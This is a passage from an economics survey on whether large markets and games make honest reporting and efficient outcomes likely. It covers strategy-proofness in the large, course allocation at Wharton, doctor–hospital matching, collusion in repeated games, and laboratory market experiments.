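Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, doubt that a mediator could know enough to design such payments. They study groups in which people may know a lot about their neighbours but have similar beliefs about the population as a whole. If the procedure treats people anonymously and its decisions converge as the group grows, voluntary bargaining still fails in the limit. Correlation between neighbours is therefore not enough to prevent the failure. Pesendorfer's common factor differs because it affects everybody.

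Lehrer and Neeman mention oil fields as an example of how hard voluntary agreement can be. Several owners often hold rights to the same field, and people in the United States generally agreed that running each field as a single unit was efficient. Yet in 1975, more than a century after the country's first oil discovery, as many as 60% of fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were still not completely unified. This fits the theory, although disagreements over oil rights can have other causes.

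### Adding up the small effects

Experimenters often use a game in which n people can give money to a fund that doubles it and divides the result equally among them. Each unit that a person gives returns 2/n to her and a total of 2(n − 1)/n to the others. With four people, she gets back 0.5 and the others gain 1.5 in total, or 0.5 each. With 100 people, she gets back 0.02 and the others gain 1.98 in total, but only 0.02 each.

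The player's total effect on others has grown, even though her effect on any one of them has become negligible. This suggests testing any large game by whether each player bears or receives the sum of her small effects on others.

| Action | Sum of the effects on others | Does the player bear it? |
|---|---|---|
| Buying one more unit in a large market | Somebody else goes without a unit worth about the market price | Yes, she pays that price |
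| Taking the congested road in Pigou's example | Nearly an hour of delay when everyone is on it | No |
| Withholding a payment from a shared project | The others must make up the whole amount or risk losing the project | No |
| Misreporting a value when everybody must pay an equal share | Tends to zero, because the report hardly ever changes the decision | There is almost nothing to bear |

The small price rise from a purchase adds nothing to the sum because it is only a transfer from buyers to sellers. The last two rows show that compulsory payment works because it leaves people with an action whose total effect is negligible, as well as its effect on each person.

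A designer can also use payments, such as a road toll, to change whether negligible influence makes outcomes worse. Neeman's bargaining procedures use the same idea, making each person's expected payoff rise and fall with everyone's total welfare. But such a scheme must fund its payments and persuade people to take part, and in the public-good example it cannot do both.

The loss can be small even when the answer in the last column is "no". In heavy traffic, for example, drivers can ignore the delay they cause and still choose nearly the best routes. Welfare can also be lost when the answer is "yes", as it was when flexible bidders had to choose between two auctions, even though they paid for what they took from others. The test identifies losses that come from ignoring other people, which making each player smaller may not remove.

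## Can a designer rely on size instead of strict truthfulness?

In a large market, a designer can often rely on size to make honest reporting nearly optimal. This helps because exact truthfulness is hard to combine with other aims. A mechanism is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The second-price auction is strategy-proof, and so is serial dictatorship, in which people take turns in a random order and each chooses everything they want from what remains. A business school could allocate its courses this way, but the first student would get her ideal schedule and the last would get whatever was left. However, honest reporting doesn't guarantee an efficient outcome, and some large markets are efficient even though hardly anybody reports honestly.

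### Honest reporting against a random crowd

Azevedo and Budish (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, propose a weaker requirement. Take a participant who doesn't know what the others will report, but expects their reports to be independent draws from the same distribution. The distribution must have full support, so that every possible report has a positive probability. A mechanism is strategy-proof in the large if, for every such distribution and every ε above zero, a large enough market satisfies

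expected payoff from the truth ≥ expected payoff from any other report − ε.

Exact strategy-proofness means that no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. A Bayes–Nash equilibrium only requires each strategy to be optimal against the one distribution of reports that the others' equilibrium strategies produce. Strategy-proofness in the large lies between these requirements because a participant might gain slightly by misreporting, but she doesn't need to know which distribution she faces.

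The uniform-price auction meets this requirement, although it is not strategy-proof. In the earlier auction for 1,000 units, truthful demand exceeded supply by exactly one, and a bidder could gain 9 by dropping her second bid. The same gain is possible in a market of any size, so the auction fails any test that covers every combination of reports.

Suppose instead that she has 1,999 rivals, who each bid either 10 or 0 for a single unit with equal probability. She still values a first unit at 10 and a second at 9. If she bids honestly, her second bid sets the price only when exactly 999 rivals bid 10, which has a probability of about 1.8%. She could bid a penny for the second unit instead. She would still win it whenever there were units to spare, and she would save about 9 whenever her second bid set the price. But this gains her only about 0.16 on average, and about 0.016 if there are 100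 times as many rivals and units. (Full support requires other bids to be possible too, but giving them tiny probabilities changes little.)

Postlewaite and Roberts excluded such coincidences by assuming replication or continuity, whereas here the randomness of the reports makes them unlikely.

Taking the distribution of reports as given generalizes price-taking. In a large auction, this distribution almost determines the price, so a bidder who takes it as given also takes the price as given. The same idea applies to school admissions, even without prices. A student who applies to a popular school cares about her chance of getting in, which depends on the share of other students who apply there. Her own application hardly changes that chance, so she can take it as given, just as a bidder takes the price as given.

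### Which mechanisms pass

Azevedo and Budish classify many mechanisms that aren't strategy-proof. Their *Supplementary Appendix to “Strategy-proofness in the Large”* (2017) contains most of the proofs.

| Mechanism | How it works | Strategy-proof in the large? |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform-price auction | All winners pay the same price | Yes |
| Double auction | Buyers and sellers trade at one market-clearing price | Yes |
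| Deferred acceptance | Schools provisionally hold their best applicants, and those they reject apply elsewhere | Yes |
| Probabilistic serial | Everybody collects probability shares of her favourite available item at the same speed | Yes |
| Pay-as-bid auction | Winners pay their own bids | No |
| Boston school-choice mechanism | Schools fill their places with first-choice applicants before considering anyone else | No |
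| Bidding-points auction | Students bid a fixed budget of points for courses | No |
| Harvard Business School draft | Students take turns to choose one course at a time | No |

Most proofs that a mechanism passes the large-market test use envy-freeness, which means that nobody prefers what somebody else gets. In a large market, one changed report hardly affects the overall distribution of reports, so a participant who copies another person's report gets about what that person gets. If she doesn't envy that person, she has nothing to gain by copying the report. Azevedo and Budish prove that it's enough if nobody envies a person with a worse lottery number. This covers mechanisms such as deferred acceptance that use lotteries to break ties, as long as people can't misreport the traits that schools or employers rank them by.

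In a pay-as-bid auction, by contrast, a winner who pays 9 envies a winner who pays 6 for an identical unit, because she could have bid 6 herself. She would want to pay less even if her bid had no effect on anyone else, so a larger market doesn't make honest bidding optimal.

The Boston mechanism fails for a similar reason. In Azevedo and Budish's example, schools A and B each have places for one sixth of the students. Two thirds of the students prefer A and one third prefer B. If every student lists her true favourite first, both schools fill up in the first round. Applicants to A then have a 1/4 chance of a place, and applicants to B have a 1/2 chance. A student who loses the lottery at her first choice gets nothing because her second choice is already full.

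Suppose a student values a place at A at 10 and a place at B at 8. Her expected value is 10/4 = 2.5 if she lists A first and 8/2 = 4 if she lists B first, so she should misreport her preference. The odds depend only on the proportions of students and places, so they are the same in a town with 600 students and a city with 600,000.

If everybody who prefers A has these values, some will switch to listing B first until the two choices are equally good. This happens when one in six of them has switched. The chances are then 30% at A and 37.5% at B, and each choice is worth 3. Nobody can gain by changing their list at this point, but students can reach it only if they predict the odds correctly. The misreports also help the students who still list A first, at the expense of those who prefer B.

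### What the requirement costs

Azevedo and Budish prove that requiring near-optimal honesty barely limits what a designer can achieve in large markets, compared with allowing any Bayes–Nash equilibrium. Suppose a mechanism has an equilibrium for every full-support distribution of participants' types, and the equilibrium outcomes change continuously with that distribution. Then another mechanism, which is strategy-proof in the large, produces approximately the same outcomes when everybody is honest. The result also requires that types be independent, with finitely many possibilities, and that participants know their own values.

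In the proof, a computer makes people's strategic choices for them. In the Boston example, students would tell the computer how much they value each school. It would use all the reports to calculate that one in six of the students who prefer A should apply to B, and then submit everyone's applications. Each student would then have the best application for the odds she faces, and her own report would hardly change those odds.

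Continuity matters because the computer has to estimate the distribution from the reports it receives. If a tiny change in the estimate led to a very different equilibrium, a single report could sometimes change the outcome substantially.

Under this theorem, participants don't have to predict what others will do, but any waste in the original equilibrium remains. In the Boston equilibrium above, a quarter of the places at B go to students who would prefer A, and the computer would reproduce that allocation.

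### Allocating courses at Wharton

The Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania adopted a mechanism of this kind for its MBA courses. The school has about 1,700 students and offers up to 350 courses per semester. It had previously used auctions with artificial money, and students reported low satisfaction with them.

Artificial money causes a problem that real money doesn't, because leftover points are worthless. Suppose a student has 900 points and likes three courses equally, and each course turns out to require a bid of 600. She gets nothing if she honestly bids 300 for each, but she gets a course if she bids all 900 points on it. So she has to guess the prices before deciding how to spend her points, no matter how many other students there are.

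*Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) describes the replacement. Students rate each course from 0 to 100 and can add or subtract value for pairs of courses. A computer searches for prices at which each student buys the best schedule within her budget and no course exceeds its capacity. In the example above, the computer would buy one of the three courses for 600.

The students got slightly different budgets because, if two students with the same preferences had equal budgets and wanted the last place in a course, any price would let both buy it or neither. Second-year students received 5,000 tokens plus a random amount of at most 80 (1.6%).

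Wharton told students that they would get their highest-ranked affordable schedule once the prices were known. A student couldn't influence her budget, which was partly random, and could hardly influence the prices, which depended on everyone's rankings. She could therefore report her preferences honestly without thinking about what others would do.

Budish and colleagues concluded from two semesters of use that the allocations were fair and efficient. Surveys before and after the change showed large gains in satisfaction and perceived fairness. However, the system's designers did this evaluation themselves. The before-and-after comparison also can't show how much of the improvement came from honest reporting, because students got a new way to express their preferences at the same time.

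It's also unclear how much the theorem guarantees for a school of this size. Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* that the formal guarantee requires far more students than possible types, where a type is a ranking of every possible schedule. One law school in their data had about 500 students and 125 classes. Choosing five classes from 125 gives about 235 million schedules, and the number of ways to rank them is far larger.

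They therefore searched for profitable misreports directly. They started from a student's reported preferences, changed the ratings of single courses, and used a new, much faster algorithm for computing allocations to check whether she got a better schedule. At two of three schools, they found few or no significant opportunities. At the third, they found a simple misreport that worked, which they had not predicted despite studying the algorithm for more than a year.

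The weakness came from how the new algorithm adjusts budgets. It may change them slightly to fill courses exactly, provided that no student envies someone with a worse lottery number. Suppose a student values popular courses A and B at 10 and 6, and course C, which always has free places, at 5. She gets B and C, worth 11 to her, so she doesn't envy a student with a worse lottery number who gets only A. But if she claims that C is worth only 1, her schedule appears to be worth 7, less than A, and the algorithm has to find another allocation. She may then get A and still take C, for a total worth 15 to her.

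They solve this by comparing her schedule with the other student's courses plus any free ones. A and C together are worth 15 to her, so the algorithm has to reject the original allocation even if she is honest. With this stricter rule, they found far fewer opportunities to gain by misreporting. Their search took reported preferences as true and tried only simple changes to them, so students might still find other ways to gain. But the simulated student had more information than a real one would.

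There is also some doubt about whether Wharton's original system was strategy-proof in the large. Its last stage gave students, one at a time, 10% more money to spend on unfilled courses. The 2017 paper states that the mechanism remains strategy-proof in the large with this stage, but the 2023 paper, which shares two of its authors, says this is not known. The question has not arisen with the new algorithm, which has so far left no places for such a stage to fill.

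### Matching doctors and hospitals

Size can also help when participants rank each other, as doctors and hospitals do. A matching is stable if no doctor and hospital both prefer each other to their current partners. Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, proved that no procedure can always produce a stable matching and make honesty optimal for everyone. When doctors apply to hospitals through deferred acceptance, honesty is optimal for the doctors, but a hospital may gain by misreporting its preferences.

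Suppose hospitals X and Y each have one position. Doctor 1 prefers X and doctor 2 prefers Y, but X prefers doctor 2 and Y prefers doctor 1. If everybody is honest, both doctors get their first choices. But X could reject doctor 1 by claiming that she is unacceptable. She would then apply to Y, which would drop doctor 2 for her, and doctor 2 would apply to X, giving X the doctor it prefers.

In a large market, this chain of applications is unlikely to return to X. Doctors apply to only a few hospitals, so many positions stay empty, and the chain usually ends when a doctor applies for one of these or reaches the end of her list. X would then have lost a doctor without getting another in return.

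*Marriage, honesty, and stability* (Immorlica and Mahdian, 2005) uses this idea to prove that the share of participants with more than one possible stable partner tends to zero as the market grows. Only these participants can gain by misreporting when the others are honest. The theorem assumes that the two sides are equal in size and that one side's preference lists have a fixed maximum length and are drawn independently at random from the same distribution. Some names on these lists may be much more popular than others, and the other side may have any preferences. In a large enough market, it is then an approximate equilibrium for everyone to be honest under the version of deferred acceptance in which the side with unrestricted preferences makes the offers.

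If the short lists contain k names and all names are equally popular, the expected number of participants on the other side with several stable partners is at most

e^(k+1) + k².

This formula gives about 64 when k is 3, whether there are a thousand hospitals or a million, but the result grows very quickly with k. In the American market for medical residencies, doctors listed about 15 programmes and there were about 20,000 positions. The formula then gives about 8.9 million, which is far more than the number of positions and so guarantees nothing. Yet Immorlica and Mahdian cite a finding by Roth and Peranson that only 21 of 24,749 applicants in 1996 could have changed their match by misreporting, assuming that year's reports were honest.

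Kojima and Pathak (2009), in *Incentives and Stability in Large Two-Sided Matching Markets*, extend the argument to colleges that each admit several students. Under some regularity conditions, the share of participants who could gain by misreporting when everyone else is honest tends to zero as the market grows. They need an additional condition to prove that honesty by everyone is an approximate equilibrium, because a few colleges might still be able to gain a lot, however large the market.

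These results don't require many copies of each hospital or college. Azevedo and Budish's version for matching markets has a fixed number of groups whose members are equally attractive to the other side, so a participant can nearly always be replaced. In Immorlica and Mahdian's model, every hospital may be unique, and short preference lists limit its influence.

### Why truthfulness and efficiency come apart

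A lottery that ignores everybody's reports is strategy-proof, since no report changes the outcome, but it can be very inefficient. Swinkels proved that a pay-as-bid auction becomes efficient as it grows, even though bidders bid below their values.

Misreporting can even improve an outcome. Suppose schools A and B each have places for a quarter of the students. Every student values A at 10, but half value B at 8 and the other half value it at 1. A student without a place gets nothing.

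With deferred acceptance and one lottery, students do best by reporting their preferences honestly, so they all list A first. The quarter of students with the best lottery numbers get A, and the next quarter get B. Half the places at B go to students who hardly want them, and the average payoff is 3.625.

Under the Boston mechanism, students who like B nearly as much as A have a reason to list B first. At equilibrium, eight ninths of them do, while everyone else lists A. All the places at B then go to students who value them at 8, and the average payoff rises from 3.625 to 4.5, the highest possible. The ratio between the two payoffs is about 1.24 at any size. Students who like B expect 4.5 under either mechanism, while the others go from 2.75 to 4.5, so neither group loses on average. The misreports reveal how strongly students feel about the two schools, which an honest ranking can't express.

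Deferred acceptance can also leave students with places they would like to swap. Suppose A and B have k places each, and there are three groups of k students:

- group 1 prefers B, but A gives it the highest priority;
- group 2 prefers A, but B gives it the highest priority;
- group 3 wants only A, which ranks it below group 1 and above group 2.

Group 1 applies to B, and the other two groups apply to A. A rejects group 2, which then takes group 1's places at B. Group 1 then takes group 3's places at A. Groups 1 and 2 end up at their second choices and would gain by swapping, while group 3 gets nothing either way. This happens for every k, even though honesty is every student's best strategy. *Efficiency and Stability in Large Matching Markets* shows that when people's preferences are correlated, standard mechanisms can remain either inefficient or unstable even in the limit. The paper proposes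 a variant of deferred acceptance that avoids both problems in large markets and keeps honesty nearly optimal.

Strategy-proofness in the large also doesn't rule out bad equilibria. The uniform-price auction is strategy-proof in the large, yet the copied bullying auction can have a price of anarchy of 100 at any size. This is possible because the definition assumes that each player faces bids drawn at random from a distribution with full support, while the bullies' rivals predict the exact bids they face.

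*Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) objects that the usual conditions limit each person's incentive to misreport separately from everyone else's, while even a small share of misreports can change the outcome substantially. If each of a million people has a 0.1% chance of being able to gain by misreporting, about 1,000 of them will be able to. The paper proposes a stronger property, under which honesty is very likely to be a dominant strategy for everyone at once in a large market.

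A designer who wants both honesty and efficiency therefore has to aim for both. The mechanism in *Fairness and incentives in combinatorial assignment* (2026) starts from a good allocation for an idealised large economy. For each finite economy, it searches for a similar allocation among those that maximise a fixed measure of welfare. If the reports are true, the resulting allocation is Pareto efficient at every size, so the large market is needed only to make honesty approximately optimal.

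## Does the argument survive when the game is repeated?

The argument survives repetition if a player's action is hard for others to notice as well as unimportant to them. Most of the results so far concern people who meet once, but treasuries sell bonds all year and drivers commute every day. People who expect to meet again can punish each other for past behaviour. If firms are patient and see everything their rivals do, the threat of punishment can keep prices high with any number of firms. If they see only a noisy total of everyone's actions, these threats become ineffective in a large market. This breaks up cartels, but it also stops large groups from protecting a shared resource.

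### A cartel of any size

Suppose n firms sell the same product at the same unit cost. If they compete on price once, they undercut each other until the price equals the cost, so the outcome is efficient even with two firms. Now suppose they compete in every period, and each firm values a profit of 1 in the next period at δ today. The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient firms.

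Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, describe an understanding that firms can reach without ever talking. They all charge a high price until somebody undercuts it, and from then on they all charge no more than cost. If the high price brings a total profit of π per period, a loyal firm gets π/n each time, which is worth π/(n(1 − δ)) altogether. A firm that slightly undercuts the others gets nearly π once and nothing afterwards. Nobody undercuts if

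π/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ π, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

| Firms | Discount factor needed | Highest interest rate per period |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.667 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.1% |

Collusion gets harder as firms join, but no number of firms rules it out. The interest rate in the table is per period, and periods can be short. If firms can change their prices daily, an annual rate of 5% is about 0.013% per day, which is low enough to sustain a cartel of more than 7,000 firms.

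With the demand and costs of the Cournot example, the most profitable price is the 1/2 that a single firm would charge, so repetition raises the price of anarchy from 1 to at least 4/3. If the firms are patient enough, with δ at least 1 − 0.36/n, the same threat can even sustain a price of 0.9, which is less profitable for them than 1/2 and raises the ratio to about 5.3.

The general result is called the folk theorem. Informally, if players are patient enough, an equilibrium of the repeated game can give them any feasible payoffs, as long as each player gets more than they could secure if the others tried to minimize their payoff. According to *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025), Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley studied such equilibria early on, and Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a key version of the theorem for players who discount the future.

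This cartel is not a serious problem for the large-market argument, because none of its firms is negligible. A firm that undercuts its rivals takes all their customers, so the rivals are certain to notice.

### Lost in the noise

Suppose instead that firms choose quantities and see only the market price, which typically varies by 10% because demand is random. A cartel could agree to limit output and start a price war whenever the price falls below some trigger. With ten firms, one that doubles its output adds 10% to the total. If the price falls by about the same percentage, the change is as large as a typical random fluctuation. With 1,000 firms, the price falls by only 0.1%, which the other firms can't distinguish from a random change in demand.

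Green (1982), in *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets* (first published in 1980), used this idea to defend the view that large markets are competitive. He concluded that firms in a market with many participants are not visible enough to sustain collusion unless information is extraordinarily precise.

A short calculation shows how weak the threat becomes. Measure payoffs so that each period's payoff lies between 0 and 1, and let D be the most that one player's action can change the probability of any publicly observed event. If the others react only to what they observe, a deviation can change their future behaviour with probability at most D. The most she could lose is a payoff of 1 in every future period, which is worth δ/(1 − δ) today. At an equilibrium, therefore,

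gain from deviating now ≤ D × δ/(1 − δ).

For the quantity-setting firms, this gives the following limits:

| Firms | Largest change in any probability (D) | Largest gain a threat can deter, δ = 0.9 | Largest gain a threat can deter, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | No limit | No limit |
| 100 | 4.0% | 0.36 | No limit |
| 1,000 | 0.40% | 0.036 | 0.39 |
| 10,000 | 0.04% | 0.004 | 0.039 |

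When the limit is close to zero, no player gives up a noticeable profit in one period for fear of what happens in later ones. Play in each period is then close to an equilibrium of the game played once, so the earlier results about large games apply.

Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014) prove a general version of this bound in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*. They borrow a condition from computer science called differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. Here it means that a change in one player's action multiplies the probability of any event by at most e^ε and adds at most γ to it. The bound then holds with ε + γ in place of D. If everybody sees the share of players who took each action, plus normally distributed noise, ε + γ shrinks at least as fast as √(log n)/n.

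Earlier results needed stronger assumptions. Green considered only trigger strategies in anonymous markets, where it doesn't matter which firm does what. Sabourian (1990), in *Anonymous repeated games with a large number of players and random outcomes*, allowed other strategies but kept anonymity, so the public signal depends only on how many players take each action. Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky (1998), in *Large Non-Anonymous Repeated Games*, dropped anonymity and traced the result to their limit on the number of pivotal players. In all three papers, everybody sees the same signal. Pai and colleagues also allow private signals, but play then approaches only a correlated equilibrium, in which players may coordinate through related information.

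All these results need some noise. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, give an example in which the players learn only whether everybody cooperated. If nobody makes mistakes, a single defection changes this signal, so it can sustain cooperation in a group of any size. But if players sometimes defect by accident, one more defection rarely changes the signal in a large group, just as one person's contribution rarely mattered in the earlier project that needed everybody's contribution.

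### Restraint disappears too

Suppose n boats share a fishing ground, and each earns 1 per season if none of them limits its catch. A boat that limits its catch gives up 1 but leaves fish worth 2, which all the boats share equally. If they all limit their catch, each earns 2. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier fund that doubled contributions, so with more than two boats, none limits its catch in a single season. The ratio of best to equilibrium welfare is 2.

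If the boats meet every season and see each other's catches, they can agree to hold back until somebody cheats. A cheat gains 1 − 2/n once and then loses 1 in every later season, so the agreement lasts if

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 − 2/n.

A discount factor of 1/2 is enough for any number of boats. The cartel needed more patience as it grew because a member who cheated could take the whole market, whereas a boat never gains more than 1 by overfishing.

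But if the crews see only a noisy estimate of the total stock, one boat's catch is as hard to detect as one firm's output. In a large enough fleet, the agreement can no longer be sustained, and every equilibrium is close to general overfishing. The noise eliminates the efficient equilibrium, but the price of anarchy is still 2 because overfishing by everyone is an equilibrium with or without noise.

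For the quantity-setting cartel, noise removes the bad equilibria instead. Pai and colleagues point out both effects and note that the price of anarchy generally improves. This is correct, but only because the price of anarchy depends on the worst equilibrium, so losing better ones doesn't affect it.

### How much does a large group need to see?

Large groups do sometimes manage shared resources well, usually by checking on individuals. Suppose an inspector checks each boat with probability a per season and permanently bans any boat she catches overfishing. A boat gains about 1 by overfishing and loses 2 per season if banned. If δ is 0.95, all future seasons together count for 19 times as much as the present one, so no boat gains by overfishing if 38a is at least 1. Checking about 2.6% of boats is therefore enough for a fleet of any size, but the number of checks grows with the fleet, from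 about 26 per season for 1,000 boats to about 260 for 10,000.

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the information a group needs must grow like this in general. They assume that each player's behaviour has some independent randomness, and they measure information by channel capacity, C. This is the most that the signals can reveal in one period about what all N players did, measured on the same kind of scale as bits of data. Cooperation is impossible if

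(1 − δ) × N ÷ C

is very large. Random checks can sustain cooperation if this number multiplied by log N is close to zero, so the two conditions nearly meet.

If the players see only one price with a fixed number of possible values, C stays bounded as N grows. Cooperation then fails once N is much larger than 1/(1 − δ), which is 100 when δ is 0.99. Earlier methods ruled it out only when N was much larger than the square of this number, which is 10,000. The improvement relies on a result in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023), which bounds incentives over the whole game instead of period by period.

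The theorem limits what the average player could gain by deviating, so a few important players can be exceptions. For example, if thousands of buyers depend on one seller's quality, they only need to watch that seller.

Punishing everybody for one person's offence works very badly in large groups. Suppose members who try still fail 10% of the time, and those who shirk always fail. Cooperation is worth 1 per period to each member, and a member who shirks gains 0.1. The group punishes everyone when the number of failures reaches a threshold. If the threshold is low, punishments are so frequent that they use up the benefits of cooperation, but if it is high, one member's failure hardly ever triggers a punishment, so the punishment has to be enormous. At the best threshold, each member must lose at least 3 periods' worth of cooperation when punished in a group of 1,000, about 800 periods' worth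 in a group of 10,000, and more than 10²⁴ in a group of 100,000.

A large cartel therefore can't rely on the threat of a price war. Sugaya and Wolitzky's example is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-approved cartel with more than 7,000 members. It monitors their sales and punishes those who break the rules with searches, fines and eventually the loss of their farms, which few private cartels have the power to do.

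A cartel may also last because it requires little of its members. *Trade associations and collusion among many agents* describes how most gynaecologists in one city jointly ended their contracts with insurers and set a minimum price. They then charged the prices they would have chosen in ordinary price competition, so the minimum hardly constrained them.

Online marketplaces such as eBay collect ratings of each participant, so the amount of information grows with the number of users. But these records have to be reliable. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2025) studies players who meet at random and can add or remove entries in their own records, and finds that those who expect to stay long enough almost never cooperate.

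### A few players who never cooperate

Even perfect observation may not be enough to sustain cooperation. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) allows for the possibility that a player is a "bad type" who always takes the same action whatever the others do. Suppose people meet in random pairs and each can cooperate or defect, with bad types always defecting. Each person does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

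If a group stops cooperating whenever it sees a defection, cooperation will soon end, because the group probably contains some bad types. If the group tolerates a few defectors instead, a rational player can pass as one of them. By always defecting, she only makes it look as though there is one more bad type. With 1,000 players, each with a 1% chance of being a bad type, this changes the probability of any event by at most about 13 percentage points. With 100,000 players, the limit is about 1.3 percentage points. Rational players in a large group therefore almost always defect, however patient they are.

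The same reasoning applies to the Cournot model if some firms might always produce their one-period equilibrium quantity. Industry profits then tend to zero as the number of firms grows, even if the firms also become more patient. Total output approaches the efficient level.

This theorem assumes that a player's payoff depends only on her own action and on how many others take each action. It therefore doesn't cover a fleet that can ban individual boats or a federation that can fine individual farmers.

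### Learning while the population changes

Threats matter only if players think ahead about how others will react. The earlier welfare bound for repeated play covers no-regret learners, who do about as well on average as the best single strategy would have done against the others' actual choices. A loyal cartel member is not a no-regret learner, because she earns π/n per period when undercutting every time would have earned nearly π against the prices her rivals actually charged. This comparison leaves out the price war that her undercutting would have started, so no-regret learners can't sustain the cartel.

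The earlier bound also required the same people to play in every round. *Learning and Efficiency in Games with Dynamic Population* (Lykouris, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) lets players leave at random and be replaced by newcomers with different preferences. A strategy that was good in earlier rounds may then be useless later, so doing as well as any single fixed strategy guarantees little. The paper therefore assumes that players have low regret over every stretch of time. A player's total regret over T rounds is again roughly √T, so her average regret per round is about 10% if her best strategy stays the same for 100 rounds and 1% if it stays the same for 10,000.

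One newcomer can change the best strategy for many people. Suppose 1,000 bidders stand in a row, and there is a free item at the end. Each bidder holds one item and would be equally happy with the next one along. A newcomer wants only the first item. The efficient response is for every bidder to move along by one, so all 1,000 would have to learn a new strategy. Leaving the newcomer out would lose only about a thousandth of total welfare, and none of the bidders would have to change strategy.

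Lykouris and colleagues therefore compare the outcome with an allocation that is nearly optimal but changes little when one person is replaced. They prove that such allocations exist in several kinds of auction, bandwidth-sharing and traffic games, and that welfare stays high even when turnover is frequent. One way to find such an allocation is with a differentially private algorithm, because its result hardly depends on any one person. Differential privacy helps learners keep up with a changing population here, while in Pai and colleagues' theorem it prevents players from detecting and punishing a deviation.

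## What do experiments and market data show?

Real traders usually get most of the possible gains from trade, often in markets far too small for the large-market theorems to explain the result. Traders in ten-person laboratory markets already realise more than 90% of the gains, so adding more traders can't raise that share much. The number of traders matters more when the rules let each trader move the price.

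Most of these experiments measure efficiency as the realised gains divided by the highest possible gains. The inverse of this ratio is comparable to the price of anarchy, but it describes the outcome people reached rather than the worst equilibrium.

### Ten traders can be enough

*An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith, 1962) describes ten markets in which students traded an imaginary good. Each buyer had a card showing the highest price she could pay, and each seller had one showing the lowest price she could accept. They called out offers until nobody wanted to trade, then started again with the same cards. This is also a double auction, but unlike in the version described earlier, each trade has its own price.

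The first market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, and supply equalled demand at $2.00. The average price was $1.80 in the first period and $2.03 in the fifth. Over the same time, the typical gap between the price of a trade and $2.00 fell from about 12% to 3.5%. This happened even though the market had only 22 traders and none of the students knew anyone else's limit.

Factors other than the number of traders affected prices. In one market, every seller's minimum price was $3.10, and trading prices stayed about 20 cents above it. When Smith repeated this design with real money, every trade in the third period was at exactly $3.10. In another market, only sellers could call out prices, and prices didn't settle at the competitive level. Smith concluded that even small markets tend strongly towards this level if traders can't collude and everybody hears all the offers.

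Smith did not vary the number of traders systematically, and he measured prices instead of welfare. A market can reach the right average price without maximizing welfare. In the fourth period of the first market, the average price was almost exactly right, but one buyer and one seller traded who should have stayed out.

Teachers have since run thousands of such markets in economics classes. Over about 9,000 trading periods, students realised 82% of the possible gains on average. Most classes played only one or two periods, so their students had little time to learn.

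In *Zero-Intelligence vs. Human Agents*, Attanasi, Centorrino and Manzoni (2020) varied the number of traders across 300 markets. The participants were 6,400 first-year students in Milan, each of whom took part in only one market of 10, 20, 40 or 80 people. Half the markets were double auctions. In the others, students bargained privately and could make an offer to only one person at a time. The competitive price was 64 and the efficient number of trades was 80% of the maximum at every market size.

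They also simulated "zero-intelligence" traders, computer programs that choose their offers at random but never buy above their value or sell below their cost. The table shows the share of possible gains that each kind of trader realised:

| Traders | Students, double auction | Students, private bargaining | Random programs, double auction | Random programs, private bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
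| 10 | 93.2% | 85.6% | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| 20 | 93.2% | 87.2% | 97.9% | 97.6% |
| 40 | 94.9% | 87.0% | 97.6% | 97.2% |
| 80 | 94.7% | 82.6% | 97.6% | 97.1% |

In the double auction, increasing the number of traders eightfold raised efficiency by only 1.5 percentage points, and the ratio of possible to realised gains fell from 1.07 to 1.06. Efficiency improved much more slowly than in the theory of the single-price double auction, where the loss is already about a quarter of one percent with ten traders on each side.

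The random programs do even better, although they know nothing about prices and so can't be taking them as given. High efficiency in a double auction is therefore weak evidence that people are price-takers. Much of it comes from the rules, which match high bids with low asking prices and forbid trades at a loss. The same rules exclude bullying, since no student could bid above her value. (The programs also had more time than the students in the larger markets, up to 32 minutes per period compared with two, so the table doesn't show that random offers are better than human ones.)

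Mistakes in these markets also tend to lose little of the possible gain. With ten traders, the buyers' values were 96, 88, 80, 72 and 64, and the sellers' costs were 34, 42, 50, 58 and 66. In the efficient outcome, the first four on each side trade, for a total gain of 152. If all five pairs trade, the gain is 150, a loss of about 1%. If the buyer with a value of 72 and the seller with a cost of 58 both fail to trade, the gain is 138, a loss of about 9%.

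Students in the large double auctions mostly traded more than the efficient quantity. Students who bargained privately traded too little, and this became more common as the market grew, rising from 56% of periods with ten traders to 87% with eighty.

Attanasi and colleagues explain this by the value of waiting. In a double auction, a trader who hesitates over a good offer may lose it to somebody else. Only the recipient can accept a private offer, so she can hold out for a better one, and a larger market has more people who might make one. In their model with two rounds of offers, a seller with a cost of 1 accepts a price of 1 in the last round but insists on 2 in the first, and some of the best trades never happen as a result.

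This is plausible, but the students had at most two minutes per period, whatever the size of the market. With forty possible partners instead of five, they may have run out of time. The simulations can't settle this, because the programs were given four times as much time whenever the market doubled. Still, the result shows that adding traders doesn't always help if traders can't see each other's offers.

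### Replaceable traders and influential ones

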